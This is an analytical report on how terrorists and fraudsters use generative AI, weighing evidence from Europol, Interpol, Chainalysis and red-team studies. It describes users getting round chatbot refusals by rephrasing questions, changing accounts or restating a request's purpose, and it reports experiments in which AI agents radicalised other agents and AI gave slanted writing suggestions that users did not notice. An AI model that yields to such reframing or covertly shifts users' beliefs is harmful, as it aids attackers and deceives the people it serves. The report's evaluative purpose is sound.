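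Few counts of this material exist. By late 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that tracks terrorist activity online, had archived more than 5,000 AI-made items from terrorists and violent extremists, according to DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists*. That was a small fraction of the terrorist and extremist content identified each year. The figure is three years old, and video generators have improved a great deal since then.

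Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), the latest annual report from the EU's police agency, gives much larger numbers. In 2025, Europol and national authorities assessed 81,862 pieces of online content for links to terrorism and referred 61,412 of them to 99 hosting companies. Europol doesn't report what share of this content was made with AI. It does report that users made images, audio and video with AI, much of it hate speech or "awful but lawful" content. Most commercial generators refuse to produce anything plainly illegal, though some users get round the refusals.

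Producing more propaganda may not give a terrorist group more influence. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, the British researchers Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) point out that everyone else, including governments that oppose terrorism, can produce more content too. A recruit can only watch so many videos. They also think that using AI could weaken a group's authority, especially if it is a jihadist group whose followers expect religious guidance from scholars and scripture. These doubts are reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured whether supporters respond less warmly to AI-made material.

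### Why fingerprint matching misses altered files

When a platform removes a terrorist video, it can compute and store a short code from the file, called a hash or digital fingerprint. Software then computes the code of each new upload and checks it against the stored codes, so nobody has to review the same video again. Companies can also share the codes without sharing the videos. Tech Against Terrorism runs a platform that archives and hashes terrorist content after staff have verified it.

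The simplest kind of fingerprint matches only identical files, because changing one pixel changes the fingerprint completely. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which give similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike. One method shrinks an image to a small grid and records, for 64 pairs of neighbouring squares, which square is brighter. The software then counts how many of the 64 results differ between two images, and might, for example, treat ten or fewer differences as a match.

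| Uploaded image | Identical file? | Answers that differ, out of 64 | Perceptual match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known image | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| The same image, saved at lower quality | No | 2 | Yes |
| A heavily edited copy | No | 19 | No |
| A new AI image on the same theme | No | 31 | No |

Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 answers, and the new AI image differs from the known one by about as much because it isn't a copy of an existing picture. The heavily edited copy does have an original, but the edits changed more answers than the limit allows.

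People edited propaganda by hand long before generative AI. Europol reports that users regularly alter official material to spread it further, and that groups sometimes prefer content made by supporters because it is harder to detect. In November 2025, Spanish police arrested a 31-year-old woman on suspicion of incorporating official jihadist propaganda into her own videos. AI lets one person make hundreds of altered versions. When a moderator adds one version's digital fingerprint to a blocklist, the others will stay up unless they closely resemble it.

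The platform could catch the edited copy by raising the limit from 10 differences to 20, but it would also catch more harmless pictures. Even a perfect match can be a mistake, since a news report may contain the same footage as a propaganda film.

Platforms use classifiers to find new terrorist material. These are AI models trained on many examples of terrorist and ordinary content. A classifier estimates how likely a file is to be terrorist material from features such as flags, speech and on-screen text, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a platform receives ten million uploads a day, of which 1,000 are terrorist material. A classifier that catches 90% of the terrorist files and wrongly flags one innocent file in 1,000 will flag 900 terrorist files and about 10,000 innocent ones, and people have to tell them apart.

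Platforms also look at how accounts behave. If 40 new accounts post different videos but all link to the same channel within ten minutes, that is suspicious whatever the videos contain. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, recommends this kind of defence. He showed that small models running on ordinary hardware can write political messages in the voice of an invented person and keep that person's views consistent. This consistency helps the propagandist but also gives investigators a pattern to look for.

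Europol says audio can be harder to detect and moderate than video or images. Files on decentralised services are hard to remove because no single company can delete them everywhere. A platform that finds a hateful but lawful AI cartoon may have no legal duty to remove it.

### Reaching and recruiting people

To recruit with AI, a terrorist group would have to find people who might listen and then persuade them. Advertisers already sort people by age, interests and mood, and a chatbot could write a different message for each audience. But Glazzard and colleagues say studies have yet to show terrorists targeting individuals this way. Muñoz González may have meant something broader, such as propaganda styled for a particular platform or for young users in general, which Europol describes.

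Europol also reports that extremists have used bots and chatbots to boost recruitment, but it doesn't name a group or say how many people were recruited. CSIS cites a report that an al-Qaeda affiliate produced a guide to radicalising people with chatbots. The guide is good evidence that the group wanted to use chatbots this way.

In one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 8,221 participants, propaganda articles written by GPT-3, a 2020 model that is now long out of date, persuaded readers almost as well as real covert propaganda written by people. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports that 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article agreed with its claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group, a gain of about 19 percentage points. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence, gives a gain of 21 points for the AI articles and 23 for the human-written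 propaganda. The two figures for AI may differ because one leaves out some of the weaker articles.

The same review includes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of an AI that made slanted suggestions. Their stated beliefs moved 13 points towards the AI's position, and fewer than 30% noticed the slant. The experiment did not compare the AI with a human helper.

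Both experiments concerned ordinary political opinions. A reader can agree with an article about foreign policy without risk and soon forget it, but someone who joins a banned organisation can lose their family, their freedom or their life. The 19 points therefore do not mean 19 extra recruits per hundred readers, or even one.

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) is more relevant because it measured extreme beliefs. "Influencer" agents talked to target agents, and the researchers compared the targets with a control group. Persuasion made the targets consider their beliefs more important, more hostile to opponents, and willing to commit more time and money. Support for violent protest fell in both groups at first. After about ten turns, it was slightly but statistically significantly higher among the persuaded agents than in the control group.

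However, the targets were also AI models, which, unlike people, have no jobs to lose or relatives who might notice a change in them. The experiment does show that current models can act as the influencer and keep up the pressure through a long conversation. Similarly, Olejnik found that his models expressed more extreme views when they had to answer counter-arguments.

AI is probably most useful to recruiters for holding long conversations. In the week-long WhatsApp trial by Gressel's team, volunteers trusted an AI partner more than a human one, though neither tried to persuade them of an ideology. A recruiter could in theory use a chatbot as a scam centre would, to keep up thousands of friendships before taking over the promising ones, but this hasn't been documented. Persuasion can also work in the other direction. The international review cites a model's discussion with a user about a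 building's collapse as possibly beneficial persuasion, and as evidence that AI can change deeply held beliefs.

The case that researchers cite most often involved no recruiter. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. A GNET article on cases from 2025 called him the only confirmed example of a chatbot helping someone to radicalise himself towards political violence. Sarai was a companion chatbot, not one created by a terrorist group, so the case provides little evidence about organised recruitment. It is stronger evidence that a chatbot can be a bad influence on someone who is already considering violence.

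Glazzard and colleagues doubt that even a clever message can turn an uninterested person into a terrorist. People tend to ignore most of what they see and interpret the rest through their friends and existing beliefs. This argument is well supported for posters, broadcasts and online adverts, but less certain for chatbots, because users can come to see a chatbot as one of those friends.

### Raising money

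The evidence is thinnest for fundraising. In *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, Blazakis (2026) argues that language models could help terrorists write appeals for donations, adapt them to different cultures, commit fraud and conceal the proceeds. He calls the models potential "force multipliers", though most of this is a forecast.

Terrorist groups could plausibly use AI to raise money through fake charities, because the methods already work for criminals who run romance scams. AI could write a fake orphanage's website, produce photographs of the children and answer donors' questions in their own languages. The donors might have no sympathy for terrorism and no idea where their money was going.

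CSIS also expects fraud to be the main way AI helps terrorist finances, but notes that terrorist groups are generally worse at fraud than gangs that specialise in it. Terrorist groups also still need bank accounts, and banks' monitoring is improving. Europol's account of how terrorists raised money in 2025 includes salaries, donations, entry fees for events, theft and fraudulent charities, but not AI. The agency lists 23 arrests for financing out of 486 for terrorism-related offences, and doesn't link any of the 23 to AI.

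Europol may have missed some cases, since a well-written appeal leaves no obvious sign of who or what wrote it. Europol found that structural links between terrorists and criminal networks were not widespread but that the two sometimes cooperated, so a terrorist group might buy a ready-made scam service instead of building one.

### Planning attacks

Until July 2026, most researchers thought jihadists were slow to adopt AI and used it largely for propaganda. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, tried to explain the slow uptake. A GNET article found that terrorist groups in Africa used AI "with little sophistication". In May 2026, Glazzard and colleagues mentioned a working paper by Thomas Hegghammer, who had observed that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it.

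Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University then published a study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions in north-eastern Nigeria. They said both factions had specialist AI units, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Fighters passed questions up to a commander or to the unit, which put them to a chatbot and sent back the answers. The units held paid accounts on several services and used them for help with weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past attacks.

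Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich told AFP that adoption was "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought".

Former members credited AI with stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One ex-fighter said the group had learned from AI not to send 200 men when 20 would do. Juelich did not measure the improvement, and she doesn't claim that any attack would have failed without AI. A group that has fought for years also learns from its losses, so a commander might credit a chatbot with a lesson he had already learned from losing fighters.

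Interviews with former members have other weaknesses. People misremember dates and exaggerate, and 27 people can't represent everyone in two armed factions. But members of rival factions with different trainers described similar arrangements, which is hard to explain if the stories were invented. The study is strong evidence that the units existed and weaker evidence of what they achieved. It also weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Glazzard and colleagues had pointed to low internet use in Chad as a limit on terrorists' access to AI, but a faction active around Lake Chad had apparently got around this by using a few specialists with internet access.

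Evidence about other groups is more tentative. Researchers believe that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones, DW reports.

Individual attackers leave better records, because police can read their devices. Courts have tested the claim about AI much more thoroughly in some of the following cases than in others.

| Case | Reported use of AI | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
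| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Discussed the plan with a chatbot companion | Accounts of a case that ended in a conviction for treason |
| Police station in Tira, Israel, March 2025 | Consulted ChatGPT before an attempted attack | Indictment of a 16-year-old |
| School in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Produced a manifesto and a plan | Allegation about a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls |
| Delhi bombing, November 2025 | Used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about weapons | Charge sheet from India's National Investigation Agency |
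| Alleged plot in Paris | Researched explosives with ChatGPT | French investigators' allegation, which the suspect disputes |

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, covers the Israeli indictment, and the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* describes the Finnish stabbing. In the Paris case, Dhafer Mellala told investigators that he was curious and denied planning an attack, according to the database's *Incident 1625*. The Indian charge sheet links the main suspect to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, according to CSIS.

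These records are better evidence that someone asked a chatbot for help than of what difference the answer made. The Delhi suspect allegedly learned from YouTube as well as ChatGPT, and a charge sheet can't show whether he would have succeeded, failed or taken another month with YouTube alone. The 2025 list at GNET also includes the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, and it is also unclear what AI added in those cases.

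Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives the largest count of such cases. Its tracker lists more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases include "mass violence" as well as terrorism and extremism. The deaths are those in the listed attacks, and AI did not necessarily cause them. The number of cases is likely to grow simply because more people use chatbots and police have learned to look for the chats.

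Records of what attackers look up can help the police. Two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives in September 2025 gave themselves away by searching the internet for instructions, according to Europol. A conversation with a commercial chatbot can leave a fuller record than a search. With an open-weight model, the only record may be on the attacker's computer.

### What AI companies' safeguards stop

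OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have published much less about terrorist users than about scammers. Blazakis compares how the public policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deal with terrorism and illicit finance, but these policies don't show how often users break them. For now, the better evidence comes from former users and outside tests.

Juelich's interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said that these tools sometimes refused requests and that accounts could be blocked, and that trained members responded by rephrasing their questions, asking their foreign trainers for help or changing accounts. The AI companies could check parts of these claims against their records, but they might struggle to recognise the users because some of the questions were ones a farmer or mechanic might ask.

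Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses. The models refused 57% outright. In 32% of cases, they gave information that the testers judged usable and beyond what a web search easily finds, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* Changing only the stated purpose of a technical request raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

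Two of the models were open-weight versions with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two don't account for the overall result. Even if all their answers had been useful, the other 25 models would still have given useful help about 27% of the time, assuming each model got the same number of questions. Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open or closed did not determine its rank, and Claude was among the safest.

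The organisation offers to work with developers on such tests, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed. It also decided for itself which answers counted as useful. On the other hand, it asked each question only once, in English, while Boko Haram's trained members kept trying. Even with a useful answer, an attacker still has to obtain materials, follow the instructions correctly and avoid arrest.

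### Whether AI widens the pool of attackers

The US House of Representatives passed a bill in November 2025 that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year. Its sponsor, August Pfluger, spoke of a "digital battlefield" shaped by AI, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, fears that would-be attackers can get meaningful help from models by asking simple questions. The bill and Hadley's concern both reflect a worry that AI could let people attempt attacks they once lacked the skill for. Small Wars Journal noted a marked rise in plots involving AI in 2025, many by people using free products.

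Glazzard and colleagues expect AI to make terrorists more efficient but see little evidence that it gives them new capabilities. They point out that terrorists usually choose cheap and reliable methods. Europol's figures support this. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in the EU in 2025, and nine of them used a blade. A chatbot offers little help with the stabbing itself, though it might help an attacker choose a place or write a manifesto.

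Wider use of AI did not bring more attacks in the EU either. Member states reported 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Completed jihadist attacks rose from six to nine, but numbers this small can change for many reasons. Better policing could also hide an increase in plots, and arrests did rise, from 449 to 486.

The sceptics also argue that exaggerated fears do harm. Glazzard and colleagues recall that leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq, and later of terrorist cyberattacks. They say no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers were using knives and vehicles. If a government spends money on preventing an unlikely AI plot, it cannot spend that money on preventing likelier attacks.

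The Nigerian study weakens the case that terrorists are only experimenting with AI, but it gives less support to the idea that AI widens the pool of capable attackers. The factions generally restricted AI to commanders and specialists, so it seems to have made existing fighters somewhat more effective. The lone attackers of 2025 fit the wider-pool idea better, but their cases rarely show that AI supplied a skill they couldn't have found elsewhere. CSIS forecasts a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers, which fits both sets of cases and could still lead to deaths.

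### Whose definition of terrorism

Any count of AI-assisted terrorism depends on what a state calls terrorism. EU law defines terrorism as serious crimes meant to intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilise a country's basic structures. This definition is a minimum, and national laws differ. Europol counts what each member state reports as terrorism under its own law. Italy reported 11 of the 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks in the 2025 figures. The attacks had no victims because they mainly targeted buildings and vehicles, and prosecutors in other countries might have called some of them arson or criminal damage.

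Violence with no clear political aim is harder to classify as terrorism. The Com is a loose online network whose members extort children, launch cyberattacks and sometimes commit murder. Canada listed one of its offshoots, 764, as a terrorist organisation in December 2025. Some EU countries treat certain crimes by The Com's members as terrorism and others don't. If a member used AI to threaten a victim, one country could count the case as terrorism and another could count it as child abuse.

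The best-known AI cases are also hard to classify. A British court convicted Chail of treason, not terrorism. The Finnish schoolboy's attack counts as mass violence, but whether it counts as terrorism depends on his motive and on Finnish law. A researcher who leaves out both cases will count fewer terrorists using AI than Tech Against Terrorism does, even if they agree on the facts.

The press summaries of Interpol's AI resolution don't mention a common definition of terrorism. A developer that receives a police request for a terrorism suspect's chats therefore can't judge the request by the word "terrorism" alone. The suspect may have asked how to attack a station, or may live in a state that charges its critics with terrorism and have asked for help with a leaflet.

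## How much crime can be put down to AI

Fraud is easier to define than terrorism and far more common, so fraud figures ought to give a better idea of how much crime AI is responsible for. Interpol published three relevant reports in 2026, but two of the figures in them do not measure what they appear to. One is an estimate that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable, and the other, from a separate report, links AI to more than half of Africa's cybercrime.

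### Crime that used AI and crime that AI caused

Suppose, using invented numbers, that police investigate 100 frauds and find that the fraudsters used AI in 60. In 45 of those, the fraudster would have deceived the victim anyway, perhaps by typing the messages himself. The other 15 would have failed without AI, or nobody would have tried them.

| Invented example | Frauds |
|---|---|
| The fraudster did not use AI | 40 |
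| The fraudster used AI but would have succeeded without it | 45 |
| The fraudster succeeded only because of AI | 15 |

AI caused only 15 of the 100 frauds. Without it there would have been 85, so AI raised the total by about 18%. A newspaper could still truthfully report that 60% of the frauds involved AI.

Detectives can sometimes establish that a fraudster used AI, for example by finding chatbot conversations on a seized phone. They can't establish how much fraud is due to AI in the same way, because that depends on what criminals would have done without it. Estimating it means comparing fraudsters who used AI with similar fraudsters who didn't, and it is hard to be sure that the two groups are otherwise alike.

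AI can also do harm in the 45 frauds it didn't cause. Suppose a fraud normally costs its victim $1,000, but AI makes the story more convincing in those 45 and raises the loss to $1,200. The 100 frauds then cost $109,000, compared with $85,000 without AI. AI accounts for 22% of the losses, although it caused only 15% of the frauds.

The count of 15 could also be too high. If a gang moves workers from its lottery scams to the extra AI frauds, some people who would have fallen for a lottery scam keep their money, and the total rises by less than 15.

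### Whether AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), published in March, estimates that AI-enabled schemes are "4.5 times more profitable than non-enhanced fraud tactics". In its press release, INTERPOL (2026) did not say this was an estimate.

Interpol took the figure from Chainalysis, which it cites in a footnote. Chainalysis is an American company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells software for doing so. Jacqueline Burns Koven, its head of cyber threat intelligence, explained the calculation to a US Senate committee in January 2026 (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*).

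Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, which Chainalysis uses to work out which accounts belong to scams. It also identifies the accounts of Chinese sellers who offer face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models, often on Telegram. Scams that had visibly paid such a seller took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams with no visible payment.

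These amounts are revenue. To find the profit, Chainalysis would have had to subtract what the gangs spent on workers, false accounts and money laundering, and Burns Koven gave no figures for those costs.

The second group also contains gangs that use AI. Burns Koven told the senators that many scammers buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. A gang that pays for ChatGPT with a bank card would therefore count as having no link to AI. All 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel's team asked about AI said they used ChatGPT, so there may be many such gangs. Including them in the comparison group would make AI look less useful than it is.

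A difference in size between the two groups would have the opposite effect. In the next invented example, a large gang earns $4 million and a small one earns $400,000, whether or not they use AI.

| | Large gangs | Small gangs | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gangs that paid an AI seller | 8 | 2 | $3.28 million |
| 100 gangs that didn't | 10 | 90 | $0.76 million |

AI added nothing to any gang's earnings, but the gangs that bought it earn 4.3 times as much on average as those that didn't, because large gangs were more likely to buy it.

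Other results in the testimony suggest that the size of the operation matters a great deal. Scams that used phishing kits (ready-made sets of fake websites and messages) were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. The figure was 238 for scams that used social media accounts bought in bulk. A small fraudster is unlikely to multiply his income by 238 just by buying a batch of fake profiles. The average payment was only four times as large for the phishing kits and twice as large for the social media accounts, so most of the gap must come from the number of payments, which was roughly 170 and 120 times as high. Gangs that handle that many payments are big operations, which buy supplies in bulk.

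The AI result has a similar pattern. Scams with a visible link to an AI seller received an average of 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89 for the rest. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518. Both gaps are about ninefold, so the typical payment seems to have been about the same size in both groups, although comparing a median with an average gives only a rough idea. Burns Koven took the extra payments as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once. That may be right, but a gang with nine times the staff would produce the same numbers.

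The 4.5 figure also covers only scams paid in cryptocurrency. Chainalysis put these at $17 billion worldwide in 2025, about 4% of Interpol's $442 billion figure for all financial fraud. Interpol applied the result to AI-enabled fraud in general, which would include fake insurance claims and bank transfers to a false supplier. The figure is good evidence that large cryptocurrency scams buy AI tools, but weak evidence of how much the tools earn them.

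### The claim about half of Africa's cybercrime

Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* relies largely on a questionnaire that Interpol sent to 49 African member countries. Police and other authorities in 36 of them replied. According to Interpol, 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI "in some capacity", 47% occasionally and 8% frequently.

The 55% is very probably the share of countries whose authorities see AI in their cases at least occasionally, rather than the share of cases that involve AI. A single case can't involve AI "occasionally", but police can see it occasionally across their cases, and the other possible answers included "rarely", "never" and "not sure". The percentages also fit a count of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and three of 36 is 8%.

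The share of cases involving AI could be far lower. Suppose AI appears in 5% of cases in each country that answered "occasionally", 40% in each that answered "frequently" and 1% in the rest. If every country has the same number of cases, AI appears in about 6% of all cases. These rates are invented, and the true share could be much higher than 6%, but the survey answers are consistent with a figure that low.

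The claim began with about 20 countries whose authorities had seen some use of AI, and it grew stronger as others repeated it. In August, INTERPOL (2026) said in a press release that AI "is enabling" 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa, which suggests that the crimes depended on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* then attributed 55% of reported digital crime to "AI-driven cybercrime".

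It is also doubtful how well police could recognise the use of AI. In the same survey, only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and INTERPOL acknowledged that most frontline officers had no training in recognising AI-made content. An officer may wrongly suspect AI because an email is unusually well written, or miss it because a cloned voice sounded real, and nobody knows which mistake is more common.

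Interpol says it checked the replies against data from security companies to eliminate bias. The companies supplied counts of infected computers, blocked malware and similar events. These counts can show that South Africa has far more ransomware detections than Kenya, but rarely whether a criminal used a chatbot to write an email.

The survey doesn't support Interpol's statement that in 2025 AI became the "core operational driver" of cybercrime in Africa. Only about three countries reported seeing it frequently. One of Interpol's examples is PromptLock, ransomware that uses generative AI to write its own code. Interpol presents it as an emerging strain in the chapter on AI, but notes a few pages later that it "remains a concept created in academia".

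Interpol can point to real cases. In Uganda, criminals used a deepfake video of a prominent public figure to promote a fake investment, and people lost more than $2 million before the authorities stepped in. Even in this case, it is hard to say how much of the loss AI caused, because fraudsters were inventing celebrity endorsements long before deepfakes, and some of the victims might have believed a photograph with a made-up quotation.

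### Why African losses seemed to double

Interpol reports that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributes the increase in victims mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen login details and automated deception.

Interpol cites a Microsoft report for the losses, but all four numbers closely match the results of two police operations that Interpol coordinated. In the first, Operation Serengeti, police in 19 African countries identified more than 35,000 victims and linked the cases to nearly $193 million in losses, according to Interpol's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024). In the second, Serengeti 2.0, police arrested 1,209 people who had targeted nearly 88,000 victims, according to Interpol's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks,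 recover millions* (2025). CyberScoop's *Interpol-led crackdown disrupts cybercrime networks in Africa* puts the second operation's losses at $485 million.

The supposed annual rise therefore seems to come from comparing what police found in September and October 2024 with what they found between June and August 2025. One investment fraud accounts for the whole rise. According to INTERPOL, Zambian authorities broke up the scheme, which had 65,000 victims and losses of about $300 million.

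| | Operation Serengeti, 2024 | Serengeti 2.0, 2025 | Serengeti 2.0 without the Zambian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | More than 35,000 | Nearly 88,000 | About 23,000 |
| Losses | Nearly $193 million | $485 million | About $185 million |

Without the Zambian fraud, losses would have been slightly lower and the number of victims about a third lower. Interpol says the scammers advertised widely to draw people into cryptocurrency, and it does not mention AI in its description of the fraud.

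Police operations like these find only a small part of the crime. Interpol's report also includes an estimate that cybercrime caused at least $5 billion in direct damage in Africa in 2025, ten times the losses identified in Serengeti 2.0. When police uncover more, crime may have risen, or they may have investigated a bigger case.

### Cybercrime's share of crime in Asia and the Pacific

Interpol's *Asia and South Pacific Cyber Threat Assessment Report 2025/2026* covers January 2024 to March 2025 and relies partly on a questionnaire answered by 18 countries. More than half of them told Interpol that cybercrime made up over 30% of the crime they recorded. Interpol did not publish a list of the 18 (Insurance Journal, 2026), so outsiders can't check the answers against national statistics.

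This figure measures cybercrime, whether or not AI was involved. Interpol's definition of cybercrime includes online scams and identity theft as well as hacking, so it covers cases where somebody pays for a bicycle on a website and never receives it. As people move their shopping and banking online, thieves follow them. Interpol links the high share to the region's rapid adoption of digital technology.

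Cybercrime's share of recorded crime can also rise without any increase in cybercrime. If a country records 30 cybercrimes and 70 other crimes, cybercrime makes up 30% of the total. If other crimes then fall to 50 and cybercrimes stay at 30, the share rises to 37.5%.

The subheading of the INTERPOL (2026) press release states, based on the survey, that cybercrime accounts for over 30% of recorded crime "across the region", but the survey can't show that. "More than half" could mean ten countries out of 18, and a small island state counts as much as a country with 100 million people.

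Surveys of this kind can also give unstable results. Interpol's African report put cybercrime above 30% of reported crime in Western and Eastern Africa (INTERPOL, 2025). A year later, the report named Western and Southern Africa instead. Cybercrime may have fallen as a share of crime in East Africa, but only 56% of the countries there answered the later survey, and Interpol labelled its chart the "perceived level" of cybercrime.

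Some other figures in the regional reports do concern AI but measure something narrower than crime. In the Asian report, Interpol cites a 600% rise between February and June 2024 in discussions of deepfakes on forums and Telegram channels popular with criminals in Southeast Asia. The number of messages could still be small, since a rise from ten to 70 is also 600%. People in general were talking more about AI that year, including criminals, some of whom presumably went on to use it.

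### Fraud totals while AI spread

If AI were causing a great deal of fraud, national totals should have risen as criminals adopted it, and in many places they did. American losses that victims reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose steadily from nearly $4 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, according to INTERPOL. But ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so chatbots can't explain the first two years of that rise.

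In Britain, the City of London Police reported a 33% annual rise in fraud losses, to about $3.5 billion. Interpol also states that fraud made up 43% of all estimated crime in the United Kingdom in 2025. Its footnote cites statistics for England and Wales for the year to December 2024, so the figure is a year older than stated and leaves out Scotland and Northern Ireland. The 43% covers all fraud, whether or not it involved AI.

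Scam losses in Singapore fell in 2025, which suggests that AI does not make a large increase in fraud unavoidable. Tan reports that victims there lost S$913.1 million in 37,308 reported scams that year, and Interpol confirms that losses were lower than in 2024. Singapore was a likely place for AI to increase losses, because criminals in Southeast Asia had easy access to AI and Singapore is a rich country where many people speak English or Mandarin, two languages that chatbots write well.

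The fall in Singapore's losses doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Banks, phone companies and police may have become better at stopping scams, and losses might have fallen further without AI. A few very large frauds can also change a small country's total from year to year. But Singapore does show that losses don't have to rise as AI spreads, at least over one year.

Without a comparable figure for earlier years, Hong Kong's count of phone scams for early 2026 gives no trend.

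The estimate of $442 billion in worldwide losses comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. Interpol gives it as the total for 2025 but consulted the alliance's report on 10 October, so the estimate can't include a full count for that year. Interpol notes that many victims never report fraud, which makes any global total uncertain. Interpol doesn't say how much of the $442 billion involved AI.

Interpol's own count, the number of fraud-related alerts its members sent through its channels, rose by 54% between 2024 and 2025. This count measures police activity, so it would rise if fraud increased, but also if detectives asked other countries for help more often, as Interpol had been urging them to do.

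### A count that labels AI

The Consumer Federation of America used FBI complaint data to estimate that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, nearly 26% more than in 2024. It put losses from AI-enabled fraud, "measured for the first time this year", at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

That is about 4% of the total. Both numbers are estimates that allow for victims who never complained to the FBI, and the $148.2 billion is more than seven times the losses people reported. If the federation scaled up the AI losses by the same factor, complaints labelled as AI accounted for roughly $0.9 billion of about $21 billion in reported losses.

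Four per cent is probably too low an estimate of how often criminals used AI, because the FBI relies on victims' reports and victims can only report AI they notice. The Arup employee learned that his colleagues on the screen were fake, so he could have reported it. Someone who spent two months writing to a fake girlfriend usually doesn't know whether a person or a chatbot wrote the replies. Victims would find it even harder to notice AI that scammers used only for translation or to research their targets.

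The same 4% could be too high or too low as a measure of what AI caused. Some victims who reported a deepfake would have lost their money to an ordinary phone call anyway. Other victims may have paid only because of a chatbot they never noticed, and their losses are missing from the count.

The federation's figures show that more than half of the reported losses from online fraud in the United States involved cryptocurrency, but that does not mean that cryptocurrency caused the fraud. Many of the victims would have sent a bank transfer or bought gift cards if the fraudster had asked for those instead. The first full years of AI counts need the same caution, especially if AI's share rises quickly. As victims become more familiar with deepfakes and chatbots, more of them will report AI even if criminals use it no more than before.

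### Jetton's forecast and Watne's view

Neal Jetton forecasts that cybercrime and fraud will rise, while Interpol's security chief, Bjørn Watne, takes the less dramatic view that AI mainly adds speed and scale. They can both be right, because crime also rises when existing kinds of crime become more frequent.

Suppose a gang sends 10,000 scam messages a week and 20 people pay. With AI it can send 30,000. The gang had already chosen the most promising targets, so the extra 20,000 people are only half as likely to pay, but they still add 20 victims. This doubles the gang's frauds without any new method. If the gang has only enough borrowed bank accounts for 30 payments, it gains ten victims instead. These figures are invented, but a shortage of bank accounts does limit many gangs.

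Watne's description therefore doesn't establish how much crime AI adds. But if he is right, police who wait for new kinds of crime will underestimate AI's effect.

The forecast in Interpol's March report is more specific than Jetton's remark. Interpol rated the global risk from financial fraud as high and expected a significant increase over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is becoming easier to obtain and fraud is cheap to start. It based the rating on member countries' views of how fraud would develop, weighting their answers. Police see a lot of fraud, so their opinion deserves some weight, but news coverage of AI may also influence it, and few of them have had a way to measure AI's effect on fraud.

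Growth in attempts is a safer prediction than growth in losses. AI has made it cheaper to send a convincing message or keep up a false friendship, and criminals usually do more of something when it gets cheaper. But losses also depend on how well banks, phone companies and victims respond, and Singapore's total losses fell in a year when AI was getting cheaper.

### Data that could settle the question

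The simplest improvement would be for police forces to record the use of AI in the same way. Officers could note the stage at which the fraudster used AI and how they know, since a chatbot log from a seized laptop is much better evidence than a victim's suspicion. Interpol could then ask its members how many cases involved AI, instead of asking for a word such as "occasionally".

Even perfect records would count only the 60 frauds in the first example, not the 15. Researchers would also need a comparison. Chainalysis may already hold the data for one, because its records show when a scam first paid an AI seller. It could compare the change in each gang's weekly revenue after that payment with the revenue of gangs of the same size that bought AI six months later. If the early buyers began to earn more than the later ones only after they paid, that would be much stronger evidence than the 4.5.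 The test wouldn't be perfect, since a gang might buy AI when it was already hiring and expanding.

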